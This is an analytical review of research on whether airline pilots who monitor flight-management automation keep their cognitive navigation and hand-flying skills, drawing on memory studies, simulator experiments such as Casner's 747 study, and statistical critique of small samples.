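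A pilot can probably let their mind wander to a holiday for a minute between altitude callouts without harm, and the short break may even improve monitoring afterwards. But the pilot still loses practice, because a pilot following along with the automation would use that minute to plan the next descent. A pilot can therefore make every callout on a flight and get almost no practice in navigating.

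The pilots knew how to announce an altitude, and when they missed a callout, they were often busy or thinking about something else. A missed callout is therefore not evidence that a pilot has lost a skill. Only an unaided test can show whether a skill has faded. The same 16 pilots took one in a separate part of the session, so the researchers could also compare unaided errors with mind wandering.

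## Whether attentive following exercises the skill

Even a pilot who pays attention throughout a flight may get little practice from it if they leave much of the thinking to the flight management computer (FMC). Descent planning is a good example because the arithmetic is simple.

### Two ways to check a descent

Suppose an airliner is cruising at 36,000 feet and 310 knots, and has to cross a waypoint at 6,000 feet and 250 knots. Descending 30,000 feet takes 90 nautical miles at three miles per thousand feet. Pilots commonly allow another mile for every 10 knots they need to slow, so slowing by 60 knots adds about 6 miles. The aircraft should start descending about 96 miles before the waypoint.

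The FMC calculates the top of descent at 99 miles. One pilot reads this figure, finds it plausible for the aircraft's height and moves on. Another works out 96 miles before looking at the FMC, and then has to explain the three-mile difference. A tailwind could be the cause, since it carries the aircraft further over the ground during the descent.

| Mental step | Pilot who reads the answer | Pilot who calculates first |
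|---|---|---|
| Pick out the heights and speeds that matter | No | Yes |
| Recall the rules of thumb | No | Yes |
| Do the sum | No | Yes |
| Judge the FMC's figure | Yes, by whether it looks familiar | Yes, against a figure of their own |
| Explain a difference | Seldom, with nothing to compare | Yes, when the figures disagree |
| Work out when the aircraft has reached the point | No, the map shows it | No, the map shows it |
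| Start the descent and correct it on the way down | No | No |

Calculating first also improves the check. If the crew had typed 16,000 feet instead of 6,000, the FMC would calculate a descent of only 20,000 feet and start it about 66 miles out. That distance looks plausible by itself, so the first pilot might well accept it. The second pilot, who had calculated first, would see a 30-mile gap and look for the mistake.

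The order also matters, because a pilot who sees 99 before doing the sum knows roughly what the result should be and can stop as soon as the numbers come close.

An attentive pilot can keep calculating during the descent. At 21,000 feet, the aircraft has 15,000 feet left to lose, so it should be about 51 miles from the waypoint, including 6 miles for slowing down. If it is still 58 miles away, it is about 2,300 feet below the planned path. Each check takes a few seconds and uses the same rules as the first.

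But even this pilot doesn't practice the last two steps in the table. The FMC will start the descent at 99 miles whatever figure the pilot has worked out. The pilot finds out whether the two figures agree, but not whether a descent from 96 miles would have gone well.

### Producing an answer and reading one

Psychologists have compared these two ways of handling information since the 1970s. In the original experiment, which McNamara and Healy (1998) describe in *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition*, some people read pairs of words aloud, such as "hot" and "cold". Others saw "hot" and the letter "c" and had to supply "cold". Everyone said the same words, but people remembered the words they had produced better than the words they had only read, which is called the generation effect. *The generation effect* (Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues, 2007)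 combined 445 results from 86 studies and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations, which is between small and medium.

The benefit depends a good deal on how researchers measure it. People who generate some items and read others may concentrate on the ones they generate. *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* cites a newer meta-analysis in which the average gain was 0.144 when the same people did both, but 0.073 when separate groups did each. The smaller figure is probably the better guide for an airline that wants some of its pilots to calculate everything first.

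The effect also fails to appear in some settings. *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?* found a benefit on one measure in one of seven experiments on learning from written passages. It concluded that such a demanding way of studying may not be worth the effort outside the laboratory. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* examines the limits of these effects when learners have to keep many connected parts in mind at once. Working out which of several instruments has failed is much more like that complex material than calculating a descent, which involves only a few numbers.

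A second line of research, on the testing effect, fits an experienced captain better because it concerns people who have already learned something and then either take a test on it or study it again. Adesope, Trevisan and Sundararajan (2017) note in *Rethinking the Use of Tests* that students who take a practice test often remember more later than students who restudy. Rowland (2014), in *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention*, found a larger benefit when the practice test made people recall the material than when they only had to recognise it. He took this as support for the idea that mental effort contributes to the effect.

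The captain learned the rules for descents years ago, and working out 96 miles tests recall of them. Deciding whether 99 miles looks right is closer to a recognition test, which helps, but less than recall does. Reading the figure without judging it is weaker than restudying, because students who restudy see the material again, whereas the FMC displays 99 miles without the rule or the working. A pilot could read correct answers for ten years without seeing the rules they were in danger of forgetting.

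Repetition can also let pilots skip the thinking. Jacoby (1978), in *On Interpreting the Effects of Repetition*, found that people who meet a problem again sometimes remember the solution instead of solving it, and then retain it less well than if they had worked it out. A pilot who flies into the same airport every week may know that the descent usually starts near a certain waypoint, and can then give an answer before looking at the FMC without doing the calculation.

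### From remembered words to working skills

Most of this research measured memory for particular words or facts, but pilots need to work out new answers. McNamara and Healy tried to address this by studying arithmetic. They trained 64 students on 20 multiplication problems, ten easy (such as 40 × 9) and ten harder (such as 14 × 9). Half the students typed each problem and produced the answer. The other half copied the problem with its answer, so both groups typed the same figures.

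On a test right after training, the students who had produced the answers were more accurate than the others on the hard problems, but the two groups improved equally on the easy ones. McNamara and Healy had expected this because they thought the benefit came from carrying out the mental operations that lead to the answer. Students already had well-practiced routines for easy problems like 40 × 9, so more practice added little, but many had to build a routine for hard ones like 14 × 9.

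However, the test used the same 20 problems as the training, so some students may simply have memorised that 14 × 9 is 126, which is what Jacoby warned about.

An earlier, unpublished study by McNamara and Healy counts against the idea that people must always produce answers to keep a skill. Students practised single-digit multiplication for three hours over three sessions, again either producing the answers or copying them. Those who copied did as well as those who calculated. Both groups got faster, and a month later both had kept nearly all of the gain.

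A veteran captain's descent calculations may resemble these easy problems. If the routine is already automatic, reading the answers might be enough to maintain it for a while. But the students could also practice multiplying small numbers in daily life during that month, while a captain has no everyday reason to calculate a top of descent. The captain is more likely to forget the rule than the arithmetic. The hard problems are a better comparison for a younger pilot who never made the routine automatic, or for any pilot diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, and the students who only copied fell behind on those.

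### Watching and understanding

Passive watching also affects how well people understand what is going on. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris reported an experiment in which people made navigation decisions for a simulated car journey. Some participants decided alone. For the others, an expert system, which is a program that recommends a choice from stored rules, helped with the decisions until it failed. These participants chose with the program's advice, approved its choices, could veto them, or, at the highest level of automation, watched it decide everything.

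After the automation failed, people who had been working with full automation took longer to make their next decision. Before the failure, they could report the basic facts of the journey just as accurately as people who made their own decisions, but they understood less about what those facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. If people had stopped paying attention, they should have missed the basic facts too.

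Endsley and Kiris's experiment comes closest to testing the first pilot in the descent example, who sees the right number and does nothing with it. But they measured awareness during the task and performance just after it, and their participants had no long-held skill to lose. The slow decisions therefore don't show whether months of passive watching would erode such a skill.

Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, class accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as a form of being out of the loop, along with monitoring and passive information processing. By their definition, a pilot who conscientiously approves each figure from the flight management computer is out of the loop. The air safety magazine HindSight (2024) is even stricter and reserves "in the loop" for people who directly control the machine, which excludes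 pilots who only follow along with the automation.

One experiment suggests that carrying out a task matters as well as thinking about it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* compared many ways of dividing a task between people and a computer. When the automation failed, people recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the task for them. A pilot who calculates every descent but leaves the FMC to fly it is in a similar position.

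### People trained to control and people trained to watch

Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens tested whether people learn from watching a system what they would have learned from controlling it. Their journal article, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982), reports on eighteen people. Their earlier conference paper, *The Internal Model*, gives the details.

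Some participants used a hand control to make an on-screen cursor follow a moving target, while others watched an autopilot do it. Occasionally, the experimenters changed how the cursor responded, so that keeping it steady required anticipating much further ahead. Participants pressed a trigger when they noticed the change. If they hadn't noticed within six seconds, the cursor's response gradually returned to normal.

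The experiment ran for six days. One group steered for three days and then watched for three. A second group watched first and then steered, and a third watched throughout. Those who steered detected the changes faster and more accurately than those who watched.

The switch after the third day bears more directly on co-flying. People who had learned by steering monitored better than people new to the task. But people who had learned by watching seemed to have only a small advantage on their first day of steering. It was gone by the second day, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. Even the group that kept watching did no better in its second three days than newcomers had done in their first three.

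The experimenters suspected that people who steered could feel the change through the hand control. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, describes a follow-up in which Kessel and Wickens removed the control's resistance. Detection did not get worse, which makes the feel of the control a less convincing explanation. Steering may also help because it lets people test a suspicion by moving the control and seeing what happens. A pilot who follows the FMC can form a suspicion but can't test it that way without taking over.

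The result suggests that airline captains who once flew and navigated by hand bring something useful to monitoring, but that pilots who have mostly monitored will not learn to fly and navigate by hand from doing so. However, the participants were learning an unfamiliar task over a few days, in groups of about six, and the task relied more on hand-eye coordination than on planning. The experiment also tested how people acquire a skill, which experienced pilots have already done, and maintaining a skill may take much less than acquiring one.

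### When watching works better

Some pilots have detected failures better with the automation on. Gawron describes an experiment by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft without being able to see the ground. The pilots controlled the aircraft's side-to-side path, its up-and-down path, both or neither, and the autopilot did the rest. They were slower to notice failures in whatever they were controlling by hand, and those were the only failures they missed.

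Gawron favours the engineer William Rouse's explanation that controlling a system helps people detect faults if it gives them useful clues and leaves them enough spare capacity to notice. Otherwise, controlling the system takes their attention away from the fault. People following one cursor had plenty of spare capacity, but people landing an airliner blind did not.

Other results don't fit either pattern neatly. In a study that Gawron also covers, people watched for engine malfunctions while doing two other tasks by hand. They caught 70 percent when they ran the engine themselves and less than 40 percent when an automated system ran it. Pilots did better than other participants but still caught less than 60 percent under automation. Gawron calls the research sparse and contradictory.

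All of these experiments measured whether people noticed a fault while the automation was running. A pilot might notice faults better by watching and still lose the ability to fly without the system. The Ephrath and Curry result is a good reason to let automation fly a difficult approach, but the experiment didn't test what the pilot would remember a year later.

### Learning by watching and by imagining

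Better support for co-flying comes from research in which people practise without doing the task. In an experiment published by Shea, Wright, Wulf and Whitacre in 2000, people who alternated between playing a computer game and watching a partner play did as well on a later test as people who had played throughout, and better on a new version of the game. The watchers saw a person try things, make mistakes and correct them, and then took a turn themselves. A pilot can't see how the flight management computer reaches its results, rarely sees it make an instructive mistake, and may go years without doing its work by hand.

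Mental rehearsal may be a closer match to attentive following. Driskell, Copper and Moran's 1994 meta-analysis, which Arthur and colleagues cited, found that mentally rehearsing a task improved performance by about half a standard deviation on average, compared with about three quarters for physical practice. The benefit of mental practice had roughly halved after two weeks, but a pilot who rehearsed on every trip would seldom go that long between rehearsals.

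Cooper, Tindall-Ford, Chandler and Sweller found in 2001 that students who already knew a procedure fairly well learned more by imagining carrying it out than by studying the written steps. Students who knew less learned more by studying. A captain who used to navigate by radio beacons could therefore benefit somewhat from mentally rehearsing the next leg, thinking about which beacon to tune and which course to set. A colleague who barely learned the procedure would have trouble picturing it, and might picture it wrongly.

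People in these experiments deliberately went through the task step by step, as in rehearsal used for refresher training. The research therefore supports co-flying only when pilots do the same.

### Active monitoring

The best argument for co-flying is that airlines could teach pilots to follow in a way that makes them think. According to Inside Science, Casner's team suggested teaching active monitoring on long flights as one way to keep pilots from losing cognitive skills. Strictly, active monitoring means predicting or calculating something before checking it against the automation, but people in aviation often use the term more loosely to mean monitoring with a plan.

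Robert Sumwalt, an airline captain who later chaired the US National Transportation Safety Board, wrote about such procedures in the magazine *Professional Pilot* in 2003. Much of his advice concerns timing. He recommended that crews finish briefings and FMC entries during the quiet part of the cruise, and put other jobs aside when the aircraft is about to level off.

The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, gave similar advice in its 2014 guide to monitoring the flight path. It asks pilots to recognise "areas of vulnerability", such as climbs, descents and turns, where a deviation could quickly become serious, and to check the flight path more often there and leave other work for later. The Foundation also warns that pilots who get no feedback may not notice their own monitoring getting worse.

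These recommendations sensibly address the distractions that made Casner and Schooler's pilots miss altitude calls. However, they mostly specify when the pilot should look, not what the pilot should have worked out beforehand, so a crew could follow them perfectly and still read the top of descent off the FMC instead of working it out.

Some monitoring takes thought but exercises a different skill. HindSight describes how much effort airlines put into teaching pilots the sequence of states the automation goes through, such as the change from climbing to capturing the assigned altitude. A pilot who predicts the next state and then checks the display is monitoring actively and gets immediate feedback. That pilot will get better at supervising the autopilot, which is useful on every flight, but knowing its states doesn't help once it has stopped working.

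Slightly different procedures would exercise pilots' unaided skills. Before each turn, the pilot could say what the next heading and distance should be and then look at the map. Before the descent, both pilots could write down a starting point and compare their figures with the FMC's. Under the existing rule, crews should already make a rough calculation of their own, but this doesn't work as practice if they see the computer's figure first.

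### What the trials measured

Researchers have usually judged training in monitoring by its effect on monitoring. Potter, Blickensderfer and Boquet (2014) gave helicopter pilots a computer-based monitoring course and compared them in a simulator with pilots who hadn't taken it. They reported that the course improved the pilots' monitoring. They did not test whether the same pilots could plan or navigate better with their equipment switched off.

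Lefrançois, Matton and Causse (2021) had 20 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator while equipment tracked their eyes. About ten months later, 14 of them came back for training. Seven studied recordings of their own eye movements alongside those of the most accurate pilots, and the other seven received general advice on monitoring. The group that studied the recordings then flew the approach more accurately. Good scanning evidently helps hand flying, but the pilots flew right after the training, so the experiment doesn't show how long the improvement lasted. It also tested hand-eye skills, which aren't the ones that co-flying most needs to protect.

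An experiment with ships' systems comes closer to testing this. Kerstholt and Passenier (2000), whose work Gawron summarises, had 30 maritime students deal with disturbances on board using one of two computer systems. One diagnosed the problem automatically, while the other required the student to enter readings from the affected equipment before it gave advice. Both gave the same advice, yet students took more wrong actions with the fully automatic system. When the experimenters removed both systems, the students who had been entering readings approached the problems in a more structured way.

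This tested the students' unaided thinking after two kinds of following, and those who had followed more actively did better. A more structured approach doesn't necessarily mean more correct diagnoses, though. The students were also still learning the job, and they took the test soon afterwards rather than after months of routine work. The result adds to the memory research by showing that even a small required contribution, such as finding and entering the right values, can change how people think without help afterwards.

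None of these trials trained experienced pilots to predict before looking, had them fly with automation for several months and then tested their thinking without it. When Casner's team recommended active monitoring in 2014, they called for research into its effect on skill retention and into whether people can get better at monitoring automation at all.

### Following that includes practice

Working out the top of descent before looking at the FMC's answer meets both of Bainbridge's conditions, use and feedback, as does predicting the fuel or arrival time at the next waypoint. The calculation also has to be new. On a familiar route, the pilot can make it new by assuming a different height or speed, for example by asking where the descent would have to start if the controller kept the aircraft 4,000 feet higher. But the pilot gets no feedback from the FMC on that answer unless someone enters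 the change.

Most flights have no fault to diagnose, so a pilot can only imagine one, such as a stuck altimeter, and work out which other instruments would reveal it. This mental rehearsal has some value for a pilot who knows the systems well. But the pilot has nothing to check the answer against, and one whose reasoning is wrong could rehearse the same mistake for years.

A pilot who checks the FMC's figures by whether they look familiar may catch some errors on that flight, but has to recall very little of how to calculate the figures.

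Even a pilot who always calculates first gets only a modest amount of practice. A long-haul pilot who makes 60 flights a year would plan about 60 descents, perhaps six days apart on average, and spend less than a minute on each. That is far more often than most recurrent training could offer, but it would still leave out the part of the job in which the pilot has to act on the figure, watch the aircraft drift from the plan and work out a new one without a computer to check it.

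## Airline pilots tested without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) ran the unaided test most directly relevant to whether following along with automation keeps pilots' thinking skills sharp. They had pilots who had spent most of their careers with automation do its work themselves. Based on a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and his co-authors, they expected hand-eye skills to have lasted even without regular practice. They expected cognitive skills to have lasted in pilots who had followed the flight management computer (FMC) closely for years, but to have faded in those who programmed it and then forgot about it.

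### The pilots and the simulator

Seven captains and nine first officers volunteered, all flying the Boeing 747-400 for US carriers. They averaged 17,844 flying hours, including 623 in the past year. About 73 percent of their flying time had been in aircraft with an FMC. A pilot with the average total would have flown about 4,800 hours in aircraft without one, so most of them had probably once done much of the work that the FMC now does.

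These are the same 16 pilots who missed altitude calls in Casner and Schooler's 2015 monitoring experiment, so the two sets of results aren't independent evidence. Werfelman wrote in *Use It or Lose It* (2015) that the 2014 study of whether automation gives pilots time to think ahead also came from these sessions. That seems to be a mix-up, since that study tested 18 pilots and used a different airport.

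Each pilot spent about five hours at NASA's Ames Research Center in a simulator set up to match the cockpit equipment at the pilot's own airline. Most of the pilots had never flown around Memphis, where the simulated flights took place, so they couldn't rely on knowing the airport. They did all the flying themselves, and as in the monitoring experiment, the pilot in the other seat never volunteered help. On a real flight, a colleague might have caught many of their errors, so the results probably exaggerate how often a two-pilot crew would go wrong.

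### Navigating by radio beacon

With the FMC unavailable, the pilots had to fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach using radio beacons. An approach chart shows the final course to the runway and the lowest altitude to which a pilot may descend before seeing the runway. It also shows the missed approach point, where a pilot who still can't see the runway must give up the landing, and the heading for climbing away. The FMC normally works through these steps by itself.

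All 16 pilots said they had received considerable training in this kind of navigation. None said they still practised it, even sometimes.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Reach the assigned altitude (twice per pilot) | 5 of 32 |
| Hold the assigned speed (twice per pilot) | 0 of 32 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |
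| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the missed approach heading | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot got through the whole sequence without an error.

Because almost everyone managed to tune the beacon and reach it, Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment. The pilots had trouble later, when they needed to look at the chart again and decide what to do next. In the clearest example, four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it when the time came. Between them they missed five altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet.

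The counts somewhat overstate the number of separate mistakes. Four pilots didn't set the final approach course and, as a result, flew two miles or more east of the missed approach point, so one omission led to two errors. The researchers defined missing the point as being more than three miles off, so some of these four may not strictly have met that definition. Three other pilots announced the point at least three miles too early or too late.

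The pilots also flew with the FMC, but the paper has no matching table showing how many of these errors they made on those flights. In another part of the session, they flew missed approaches by hand along a route stored in the FMC, and went off course on 3 of 32. Without the FMC, 6 of 16 pilots failed to fly the published heading. The comparison is rough, because the researchers used a different measure of being off course in each case.

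### Three faults with the alerts switched off

The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that tell pilots when an instrument system has failed, then introduced three faults. They made the altimeter on the pilot's side lag, and they skewed the heading indicator. The other altimeters and heading indicators still worked, so the pilot could find the correct readings by looking across the cockpit. Finally, they blocked the pitot-static system, which senses the air pressures used to measure airspeed, so every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong.

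| Pilots, out of 16, who | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading indicator | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Strayed from the altitude or heading, or came near a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. Twelve disregarded the flight director and trusted the lagging altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. All five pilots who didn't check the other altimeters made this error, but so did seven of the eleven who checked. With so few pilots, a split this uneven would occur about 18 percent of the time even if checking made no difference. Some pilots may also have checked the other altimeters only after they had strayed.

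The false airspeed caused the most alarming result. Fifteen of the 16 pilots slowed down until they set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn that the aircraft is close to a stall, when the wings no longer produce enough lift. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Eight pilots had no more than two warnings before they solved the problem, and the other eight had between 4 and 13.

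This doesn't show that 15 pilots had lost a skill. Every airspeed indicator was wrong, so pilots couldn't find the right speed by checking the other instruments. The researchers also didn't test pilots who had just practised the same problem, and perhaps most of those would have triggered the stick shaker once too. The number of warnings per pilot ranged from two or fewer up to 13, which is better evidence that some pilots coped much worse than others.

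Some of the pilots may never have learned to troubleshoot well. Casner told Inside Science that "we're not really teaching how to plan for investigating and troubleshooting." Thirteen of the 16 did say their early training included considerable practice with puzzling instrument readings, and seven said they at least sometimes practised this in recurrent training. But those seven handled the three faults no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggested airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, which wouldn't prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones.

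### How well hand flying held up

The pilots' hand flying was less secure than the usual summary of the experiment implies. In that summary, pilots kept their hand-eye skills and lost their cognitive ones. The contrast goes back to the 1971 experiment, and *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) still cites research from the 1970s for the view that different flying skills decay at different rates.

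Casner and colleagues had the pilots follow routes stored in the flight management computer, which handled the navigation. The pilots flew part of the time on autopilot, part by hand with the flight director showing them which way to steer, and part on raw data, using only the basic instruments with the autopilot and flight director off. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or let the course needle reach the edge of its scale.

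Pilots flying on raw data did well on the approach, making only 6 errors in 128 assignments. They did much worse on the missed approach, when a pilot has to add power, climb, turn and control the speed within a short time. There they broke the speed limits on 12 of 32 assignments, compared with 2 of 32 for pilots using the flight director.

The text of the paper reverses these two conditions and puts the higher error rate on flights with the flight director. The table is probably right, because the paper's explanation is that the busy missed approach overwhelmed pilots' scanning and control skills, which they need most when they have no flight director. The text's odds ratio of 9 matches the size of the difference in the table, since (12 ÷ 20) ÷ (2 ÷ 30) = 9, but it would be the same if someone had swapped the columns.

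The raw-data results add up to 34 errors in 336 assignments, or 10 percent, compared with 27 in 160, or 17 percent, on the navigation test. On the missed approach alone, the raw-data error rate was 23 percent. The paper doesn't statistically compare the two kinds of skill. The percentages aren't strictly comparable either, because being 11 knots too fast counts as one error, and so does climbing away in the wrong direction, which could take an aircraft towards high ground. The argument that cognitive skills had suffered more therefore depends on how serious the errors were as well as how many there were. But some of the hand-flying errors were also large. When pilots missed a speed on the raw-data arrival, they missed it by an average of 42 knots.

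Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, but only two said they ever practised with it off. Casner and colleagues thought that following the flight director's cues probably doesn't keep scanning skills sharp, and recommended more practice on raw data. They also warned that their findings might not hold for future pilots if flight schools spend less time on basic hand flying. The pilots they tested had all learned to fly on raw data, and many younger pilots will have had far less practice at it before moving to an automated cockpit.

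### Other tests of hand flying

Larger studies have found more worrying results for hand-eye skills, especially among pilots who rarely use them. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline, and he later published the work in a journal with three colleagues. The pilots flew a raw-data approach in a simulator with one engine shut down and a crosswind, then abandoned the landing and climbed away. An examiner judged that 78 percent flew to the standard the airline wanted and that the other 22 percent were weaker but tolerable. All the pilots had just passed their regular licence check. A second examiner independently scored 16 of the flights and disagreed about only one.

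Pilots' total flying hours were not significantly correlated with how well they flew, but their recent practice was. After adjusting for total hours, Ebbatson found that pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held a steadier airspeed on the instrument approach, with a correlation of −.436 between recent practice and variation in speed. This was the strongest correlation with recent practice, but he compared practice with more than 70 measures of flying, so a few correlations would have appeared by chance. The pilots averaged only three manual approaches a month. Part of the correlation could also arise because pilots who are good at hand flying may be more willing to switch the autopilot off.

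*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reported worse results from 30 US airline pilots. They flew a takeoff, an engine failure during takeoff, a holding pattern, an instrument approach and a missed approach without the flight director, autothrottle, flight management computer or map. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence. The average grade was below 4 on all five manoeuvres, ranging from 3.2 for takeoffs to less than 2.4 for holding.

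This comparison has an advantage over the one in the 747 experiment, because every airline pilot must once have met the licensing standard. But these pilots had no briefing on the manoeuvres, unlike candidates who prepare for a licence test, so a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean that they had lost skill. The manoeuvres also tested thinking as well as hand-eye skill. Without a map, a pilot has to work out how to enter a holding pattern and keep track of the aircraft's position as it circles. The holding pattern got the lowest grade, which fits the view that pilots find the thinking harder than the steering.

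The pilots in Gillen's study were overconfident. All 30 agreed at least somewhat that they could fly a takeoff with an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on raw data. Pilots who overrate their skills may see little reason to practise. Pilots of widebody aircraft did no worse than pilots of smaller ones, although they make far fewer landings. Gillen noted that the widebody pilots had more experience of older aircraft, and this may have made up for their fewer landings. The groups had only 12 and 18 pilots, so the study could also have missed a modest difference.

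Two German studies did find a difference between long-haul and short-haul pilots. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from a European airline. The airline picked all but two of the pilots at random and scheduled the session as part of their duties, which avoids the risk that only confident pilots volunteer. After the autopilot failed on the way into Munich, each pilot had to fly a raw-data approach and land. Seven captains and two first officers went outside the limits for a licence test.

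The captains averaged over 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, while the first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. Lack of practice is a plausible explanation for the captains' results, but other differences might also have helped the first officers. The captains were 20 years older on average and flew an Airbus A340, which weighs more than four times as much as the first officers' A320. The first officers' latest simulator sessions had included manual flying, while the captains' had concentrated more on operational decisions.

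*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), a larger experiment, tested captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets, so the result no longer depends on comparing old captains with young first officers. Among 126 randomly selected pilots, the type of fleet predicted accuracy on a raw-data approach better than any other factor, and long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than total experience or time since flight school. Long-haul pilots tend to fly larger aircraft, however, so the comparison may not completely isolate the effect of practice.

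None of these studies followed the same pilots as their skills declined. The closest comparison is a 1995 experiment, described by Haslbeck and colleagues, in which Veillette compared pilots used to automated cockpits with pilots used to conventional ones. When they flew by hand, those used to automation strayed significantly further from the ideal flight path.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that, in data from one large airline, 30 percent of pilots used too much rudder, in a repeated back-and-forth pattern, after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. This figure alone is not enough to conclude that the pilots had once flown better.

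Across these studies, hand-eye skills seem to last well enough for most pilots to fly a tolerable approach, but they are noticeably worse in pilots who seldom fly by hand. Co-flying could do little about this, since following the autopilot gives a pilot no practice at moving the controls.

### The link with mind wandering

In the 747 experiment, the most important evidence on whether following along with the automation keeps cognitive skills sharp comes from the thought probes. Pilots reported mind-wandering in 20 percent of their answers when they navigated with the flight management computer (FMC), and in 5 percent when they navigated without it.

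Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56) and had more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (.76). A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. Squaring these correlations shows that variation in mind wandering went with about 31 percent of the variation in navigation errors and 58 percent of the variation in stall warnings.

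Sixteen pilots are too few to pin these numbers down. Fisher's method gives a rough range for the true correlation by converting *r* to another scale, on which the uncertainty depends only on the number of people, *n*:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)]

standard error of *z* = 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3)

For *r* = .56, *z* is 0.633. With 16 pilots, the standard error is 1 ÷ √13, or 0.277. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.544, on either side of *z*, from 0.09 to 1.18. Converting these limits back to correlations gives .09 and .83. The same steps give an interval from .42 to .91 for the stall warnings.

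The link with navigation errors could therefore be almost nothing or very strong. Mind wandering would predict less than 1 percent of the variation in errors at the bottom of the interval and nearly 70 percent at the top. The link with stall warnings looks more certain, but Fisher's method works best when scores follow a bell curve, and the stall warnings didn't. Eight pilots had most of the warnings, so a few pilots could strongly influence the result.

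The stall warnings were also only one of several outcomes the researchers could have compared with mind wandering. They set out to examine all three instrument faults but reported a correlation only for the false airspeed. If they found no correlation for the altimeter and heading indicator, the link between mind wandering and diagnosing faults in general is weaker than .76 suggests.

John Hansman, who directed MIT's International Center for Air Transportation, told Inside Science that 16 pilots was a reasonable number because realistic simulator studies are expensive and difficult to run. That is a fair reason for using a small sample, but the estimates are still imprecise.

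### Why inattentive pilots might do worse

Casner and colleagues suggested that the weaker pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the FMC and had lost their navigation skills as a result, though they wrote only that retention "may depend" on how far pilots follow along. Their explanation assumes that a pilot's wandering thoughts in one session reflect how that pilot had behaved over years of ordinary flights. Some pilots' minds may have wandered in the session because they had slept badly or found the simulator dull.

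Another possibility is that some pilots concentrate poorly on any task. They would daydream while the FMC navigated, and when they had to navigate themselves, they would forget to return to the chart because nothing prompted them. Two pilots who knew equally well how to navigate could then make different numbers of errors.

To correlate mind wandering with stall warnings, the researchers used the pilots' probe answers from the entire session, including when they flew by hand and navigated without the FMC. For navigation errors, the abstract refers to mind wandering while pilots used automation, but the results section doesn't specify which flights the answers came from. If some came from the unaided flight, inattention during the test itself could explain part of the correlation.

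A general difference in attention remains a serious alternative explanation, though some of the results count against it. Pilots' minds rarely wandered while they navigated without the FMC, and how much a pilot's mind wandered was not significantly linked to errors in course, altitude or speed in the hand-flying tests. Pilots who were inattentive at everything should arguably have flown worse by hand too. However, pilots flying by hand have a moving needle to bring their attention back, and many of the hand-flying tasks produced so few errors that a link would have been hard to detect.

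Lost skill could also lead to inattention. A pilot who can no longer navigate by beacon may have trouble anticipating what the FMC will do next. Following along would then be harder and less interesting, so the pilot's mind would wander more.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers measured each pilot's skill only once. The pilots reported that they had trained thoroughly, but the researchers had no earlier scores to compare with the new ones. A pilot who missed the final approach course in the simulator might have been just as likely to miss it 20 years earlier. The pilots also differed in how long they had flown older aircraft, and someone with 10,000 hours in them would presumably start with more skill than someone with 1,000. The paper has no analysis that accounts for this.

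The experiment also had no comparison group, such as pilots who still navigated regularly by beacon, flying the same approach in the same simulator with the same unhelpful copilot. If those pilots had made as many errors, the task itself would have been the cause. If they had made hardly any, the case for skill loss would be much stronger.

### Two readings of the same result

Even if the errors do reflect lost skill, both sides of the argument about co-flying can use the result. A supporter can point out that the pilots who kept their minds on the flight did better, and argue that following along may have protected their skills and that airlines should encourage more of it.

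The pilots' results as a group support the sceptical view that following along, as they actually did it, had not kept their beacon navigation skills in good order. Standard procedure had required all of them to check the FMC's work for years, and they practised beacon navigation in no other way. If checking had been enough, most should have flown the approach without trouble, but 15 of the 16 made at least one error.

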